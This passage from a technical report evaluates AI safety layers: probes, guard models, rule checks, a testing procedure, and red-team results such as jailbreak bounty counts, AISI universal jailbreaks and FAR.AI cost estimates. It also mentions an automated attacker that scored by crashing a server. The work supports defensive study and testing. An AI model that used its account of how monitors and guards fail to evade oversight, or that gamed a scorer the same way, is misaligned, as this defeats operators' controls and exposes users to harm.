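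Most of these changes did not show up in overall accuracy. At the twentieth token, 2.76% of verdicts flipped, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points because the flips in the two directions nearly cancelled out. Khatri therefore recommends comparing verdicts case by case. The tasks were spotting spam and judging the tone of film reviews, so these figures could understate the sensitivity of a safety probe with a strict threshold.

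### Carrying a probe to a different model

A probe's weights mean nothing on an unrelated model, whose vectors may even have a different length. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, got round this by describing each text through its similarity to a fixed set of example texts, which they call anchors. For each text *x*, they join the activations from all model layers into one long vector *g*(*x*). The text's coordinate for anchor *a*ᵢ is the angle between the two vectors:

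*r*ᵢ = arccos( *g*(*x*)·*g*(*a*ᵢ) / (‖*g*(*x*)‖ ‖*g*(*a*ᵢ)‖) )

With 600 anchors, every text becomes a list of 600 angles, whatever the size of the model. A developer can train a probe on one model's lists and apply it to another model without new labels, after running the anchors through the new model once.

For detecting unsafe replies, moving the probe lowered AUROC from 0.949 to 0.864 on one dataset and from 0.875 to 0.836 on another. On GPT-OSS-20B, which comes from a model family outside the original group, AUROC fell to 0.575 and 0.669. Those two estimates are uncertain, partly because newer models wrote so few unsafe replies to test on. A probe that predicts whether a model will solve a mathematics problem failed more clearly. It scored 0.524 when moved to GPT-OSS-20B, barely better than chance, while a probe trained on that model scored about 0.785. The information was present in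 GPT-OSS-20B, but not where the transferred probe measured it, and detecting this required labelled examples.

Detection at a 10% false-positive rate fell more than AUROC did, and a busy service might accept a rate of only 0.1%. A transferred probe is therefore best treated as a starting point while the operator collects data on the new model.

### What the detector has learned to read

A detector can keep its error rates without using the rule it is supposed to check. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, audited probes and guard models meant to check whether a described case breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. Their own probe reached an average AUROC of 0.952 across 20 areas of regulation. It scored 0.955 when they deleted the rule from the input and retrained the probe, and the same with a rule from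 an unrelated area, because it had learned what a violation usually sounds like.

Some guard models, including Llama Guard 3 as tested here, never receive the rule. Latent Policy Guard does take the operator's policy as input, and it correctly identified the governing clause in 91% to 95% of cases. But replacing that clause with one that permitted the conduct changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases.

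To remove every shortcut, Sadhu and colleagues built a test in which neither the rule nor the case predicts the answer alone. An example in the same form would be:

| | Records kept for 30 days | Records kept for 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: delete records within 90 days | Complies | Violates |
| Rule: keep records for at least a year | Violates | Complies |

The probes and guards not trained on this test scored between 0.50 and 0.54, about the same as guessing. The best probe trained on it scored 0.670. A general model scored 0.507 when it had to answer at once, and 0.849 on a sample of the cases when it could reason step by step first.

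The test is harsh because it requires comparing numbers, which ordinary code does better than any of these detectors. Models may find policies about topics easier to follow. Uber's allowlist, for instance, clearly changed its model's verdicts. But an operator who edits a guard's policy cannot assume that its verdicts will change to match, and should test the guard on cases whose correct answer changes with the edit.

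The audit also shows how much a guard's measured performance can depend on its threshold. At their default thresholds, the guards caught only 8% to 22% of regulatory violations. Sadhu and colleagues then reset each threshold using ten labelled pairs of cases. The table gives F1, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct.

| Detector | AUROC | F1 at original threshold | F1 after re-setting |
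|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | 0.908 | 0.158 | 0.804 |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | 0.875 | 0.124 | 0.715 |
| HarmBench classifier (7 billion) | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.656 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion) | 0.749 | 0.265 | 0.580 |
| General model as judge (8 billion) | 0.901 | 0.831 | 0.817 |

Most of the guards' apparent failure came from thresholds set for other kinds of harm. However, resetting the thresholds helped less than the new scores suggest. If half the cases are violations, as the paired design suggests, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.667, higher than two of the reset guards. The cases were also easy to classify by their wording. A direction that separates positive from negative film reviews reached an average AUROC of 0.914 on them, higher than any guard in the table.

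### The upkeep of rules and schemas

A model update cannot change a rule's result on a given call, but the rule goes out of date when the shop's tools or policy change.

Suppose the owner raises the daily refund limit from $200 to $300 but edits only the refund rule. The schema still caps each refund at $200, so the assistant cannot refund a $250 coffee machine. Similarly, if the payment company starts expecting amounts in cents, the layer would approve a refund of 45, meaning dollars, and the customer would receive 45 cents.

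A new model can also change which calls reach the rules. If it omits confirmations more often, the same rule will block more calls and more customers will have to wait.

| What changes | Probe | Guard model | Rules and schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the protected model | Check the threshold and detection again | Same scores for the same text, but test on the new model's replies | Same verdicts, but check how often calls fail |
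| Customers or their messages | Check both error rates on recent traffic | Check both error rates on recent traffic | Look for cases that no rule covers |
| Tools | Add examples of any new misuse | Update the description of the assistant's job | Write new schemas and rules before launch |
| Policy | Label new examples and retrain | Edit the policy or retrain, then test that verdicts change | Edit every copy of the limit |

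Errors in rules are usually easier to find than drift in a classifier, because a developer can test the rules in seconds on a list of calls whose correct verdicts are known.

### A test procedure

The procedure below draws on Gao's method of freezing every choice before the final test and on Shire and Kim's advice to re-measure after each update.

1. **Define an alarm.** Decide whether one case is a message, a conversation or a task, what the layer may read, and what it does when it flags something. Set the highest acceptable false-positive rate for that unit.
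2. **Collect separate data for training, for setting the threshold and for the final test.** Keep all versions of one conversation in the same set. Take the harmless cases from real traffic, and report separately on those that merely sound harmful.
3. **Check that there are enough cases.** A limit of 0.1% needs about 3,000 harmless test cases without a single false positive. If the shop has only 300, it can support a limit of about 1% and should say so.
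4. **Freeze the layer and run the final test once.** Report the false-positive rate and the miss rate with their margins of error. Anyone who adjusts the threshold after seeing the results needs fresh test data.
5. **Find out what the layer reads.** Compare it with a simple classifier that counts words. For a guard with a written policy, reverse a rule and see whether the verdicts reverse too.
6. **Run the layer on live traffic without letting it act.** Have people review what it flags and a random sample of what it passes. Then switch it on for a small share of traffic, because refusals change what an agent does next.
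7. **Store the harmless prompts and a set of labelled harmful ones.** Before any new model, prompt format or serving set-up goes live, run both sets through it. If the false-positive rate has moved, re-set the threshold, then check how many harmful prompts the layer still catches.
8. **Keep a list of test calls for the rules and schemas.** For the shop, it would include a daily total of $199.99, one of exactly $200, a confirmation for the wrong amount, and two refunds that arrive together. Run the list after every change to a tool or policy.
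9. **Repeat the live review on a schedule.** Traffic can change when nobody has touched the system, and the stored prompts slowly stop resembling what customers write.

A shop with 200 conversations a day would take 15 days to collect 3,000, and longer if staff have to confirm that each one is harmless. It could launch sooner if staff handled flagged conversations at first, because it could then accept a higher false-alarm rate while it gathers evidence for a lower one.

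## Tests by people trying to defeat the layer

A test set shows how a layer handles harmful cases that somebody has already collected. Someone trying to defeat the layer will look for a case unlike those and keep looking after each refusal. Companies therefore pay people to attack their systems, a practice called red teaming.

### Why a fixed test set overstates protection

A miss rate averages over all recorded attacks, but an attacker needs only one success. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries.

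Real attempts to defeat the layer are not independent. Variations on a failed idea tend to fail too, which helps the defender. But an attacker also learns from each refusal and can reuse an approach that works. Once an attacker has found one, the layer may miss close to 100% of that person's attempts, whatever its miss rate on the test set.

Developers also train on the attacks they know about, so scores on those attacks rise faster than overall protection does. After researchers found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks that technique in over 99% of cases (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The repair evidently worked, but we can infer almost nothing from that figure about how well the classifier would block the next technique.

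Recorded attacks are still worth keeping. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes rerunning the successful attacks from earlier test periods to check that the old fixes still hold, alongside a new round of red teaming. Live testing can also expose faults outside the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through even when the classifier worked, and testing the classifier on stored text would probably miss those bugs.

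### How to design and score an attack test

For Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham's team used a procedure that Sharma and colleagues had developed for the earlier version:

1. **Set target questions.** The researchers chose eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers had to find a single method that drew detailed answers to all of them, known as a universal jailbreak.
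2. **Set a standard.** A model without safeguards answered each question, and a language model turned the key information in those answers into a marking scheme.
3. **Grade the answers.** Language models marked what each tester obtained. An answer counted if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score.
4. **Count serious failures.** A method that succeeded on at least six of the eight questions was a "high-risk vulnerability".
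5. **Pay by result.** The bounty grew with the number of questions answered, up to a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the round.

The comparison with an unguarded model matters because an attack that gets past a layer can still produce a poor answer. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. On the same questions, its accuracy fell to 32.3% with one kind of attack and 49% with another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

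Scoring rules need testing as well. Kramár and colleagues used an automated system to search for attacks on Gemini, and in early runs it sometimes earned points by crashing the server, because the scoring counted a missing reply as a success. They changed the rule to count it as a failure.

Cunningham and colleagues report serious failures per thousand attempts, counting each query sent to the model as one attempt. In the last of their four rounds, testers made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or roughly one every half-minute, so most attempts must have been small variations rather than new ideas. The count excludes users who had 5% or fewer of their queries refused, because they might have been using the programme for something else.

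### The counts for Anthropic's four systems

The rates are uncertain because there were so few failures, so the table adds exact 95% Poisson intervals calculated from the published counts. The lower limit is the rate at which a count at least as high as the published one would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which a count at least as low would occur 2.5% of the time.

| System | Protected model | Attempts | Serious failures | Per thousand attempts | 95% interval |
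|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

Cunningham and colleagues call the production system the most robust of the four. It has the lowest failure rate, but its difference from the cascade could be due to chance. If the two systems had the same true rate, the production system would have had at most one of their six combined failures about half the time, because it faced fewer attempts. Even against the last generation, which had 13 failures, a result this favourable would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The company would need roughly 7.6 million attempts on each system to have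 an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.0088 and 0.0051 at the usual 5% significance level.

Pooling the results gives somewhat stronger evidence. The three newer systems, which all evaluate a reply together with its prompt, had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts between them. If the newer and older systems had the same true failure rate, a split at least this favourable to the newer ones would occur about 4.5% of the time. This modestly supports the newer design, but the evidence is a little weaker because the grouping was chosen after the counts were known.

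The intervals are also probably too narrow, because a tester with one good idea may submit several versions of it.

The rounds differed in other ways too. For the last two systems, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with their marking schemes, and shifted the rewards towards methods that answered more questions. The net effect is unclear, because sample marking schemes should make testers more effective, but lower rewards for partial success could discourage people from submitting a method that answers only six questions. The protected models also differed, although Cunningham's team doubts that this mattered much, because in the earlier work the system's robustness depended mainly on the classifiers.

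The hours needed to find a failure are also hard to compare. Four methods got the first system to answer all eight questions, and testers reported that these took an average of 27 hours. Only one such method worked against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Serious failures of the cascade took 33 hours on average, and the production system's only one took 30. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the production system's quickest failure took longer than any other system's. But this comparison favors the production system, because a system with 13 failures has more chances of a quick one than a system with one failure.

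No one in the bounty programme found a method that got the cascade to answer all eight questions. Expert testers outside the programme did, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's result therefore partly reflected who took part and what tools they had.

### Why Google's researchers reached a gloomier conclusion

The same month, Kramár and colleagues wrote that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and that for requests about cyberattacks they were "a long way from adversarial robustness". They cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who argue that such robustness is extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, to achieve.

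Google counted each missed prompt as a failure, whereas Anthropic counted a serious failure only if one method produced at least six sufficiently detailed answers. Suppose a layer missed 42% of attack prompts, about the rate for Google's selected probe on its red-team set, and the misses were independent. An attacker who asked eight questions once each would get at least six past the layer only about 7% of the time. A good attack makes misses correlated, so the 7% only illustrates how much the definition of failure matters.

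The denominators differ even more. Google's team checked that its red-team prompts got harmful answers from the model, so its miss rate covers attacks that would work without a monitor. Anthropic divided by every query its testers sent, including failed drafts.

How hard a layer is to defeat also depends on the subject. Requests for help with a cyberattack are hard to tell from ordinary security work, while fewer innocent requests resemble questions about weapons. Davies (2025), the red-team lead at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that defeating safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Google's probe was also disadvantaged because it read only the user's input, while Anthropic's newer classifiers could also react to the model's reply.

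Google's attackers tried less hard than Anthropic's, so greater effort does not explain the gap. In Google's test, a language model wrote each red-team prompt in a single pass. An earlier version let the model revise its prompts after feedback, but the team dropped this because the results were not significantly better. Anthropic's testers were people who worked for weeks with large bounties on offer. The low failure rate in Anthropic's test is compatible with Google's pessimism, since a skilled attacker can still get through after enough attempts even if the failure rate per attempt is tiny.

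### Tests by government institutes and other outsiders

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. By the time of the report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. For biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours to defeat those of another model released six months later. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defences. In data from a public competition, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack.

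Later results follow the same pattern. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not check the final version because of a configuration problem. The institute's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which may describe the same test.

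FAR.AI, a research non-profit, removed one weakness of these comparisons by attacking four models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how it ran several hundred thousand automated prompts and estimated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak here means a method that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

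| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 ($24 for cyber requests alone) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |

A gap of more than a hundredfold on the same test is good evidence of relative strength, at least against the attacker these figures assume, who puts in little effort of their own. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks found about tenfold, so a specialist could probably find one for less.

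FAR.AI tested complete systems, which combine safety training with control layers. OpenAI had added activation-reading classifiers to GPT-5.6's safeguards, but the result cannot show how much the classifiers contributed. To measure that, a tester would have to attack the same model with the classifiers switched on and off.

The shop should also weigh an attacker's effort against the reward. Few people would spend 30 hours trying to defeat the shop's fraud guard for a single refund, but a method they can repeat or sell is worth far more, so the shop should ask testers how easily a successful method could be reused.

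### What it means when testers find nothing

Testers spent 1,736 hours on the production system and found no method that got it to answer all eight questions. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about one such method per 580 hours, which is roughly a week and a half of full-time work for ten people. This limit applies only to attackers with the same skills and tools as these testers, and the experts who defeated the cascade had better tools.

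According to Anthropic, the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours testing Claude Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The model came out on 9 June 2026. By 12 June, the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

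These events are consistent with the earlier result because the Amazon method was narrow. Anthropic says that less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the original and repaired safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. However, the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

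People can disagree about whether a finding counts as a failure. Kovacs, writing for the trade publication SecurityWeek, reports on another claimed jailbreak of Fable 5. The company replied that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

To make such judgements more consistent, Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale. It rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest level, whatever its other scores. In the company's example, a method that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every scanner now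 detects it.

Under a scale like this, the number of serious failures can fall because outside tools have improved, even if the layer is no stronger. A tester who wants to compare results over time should keep the old answers and grade them again by the current standard. The shop could do the same with its fraud guard, but it should first decide what counts as a failure. A refund that breaks a written rule would always count, but a reply that repeats the public returns policy would not, even if a tester had to trick the assistant into giving it.
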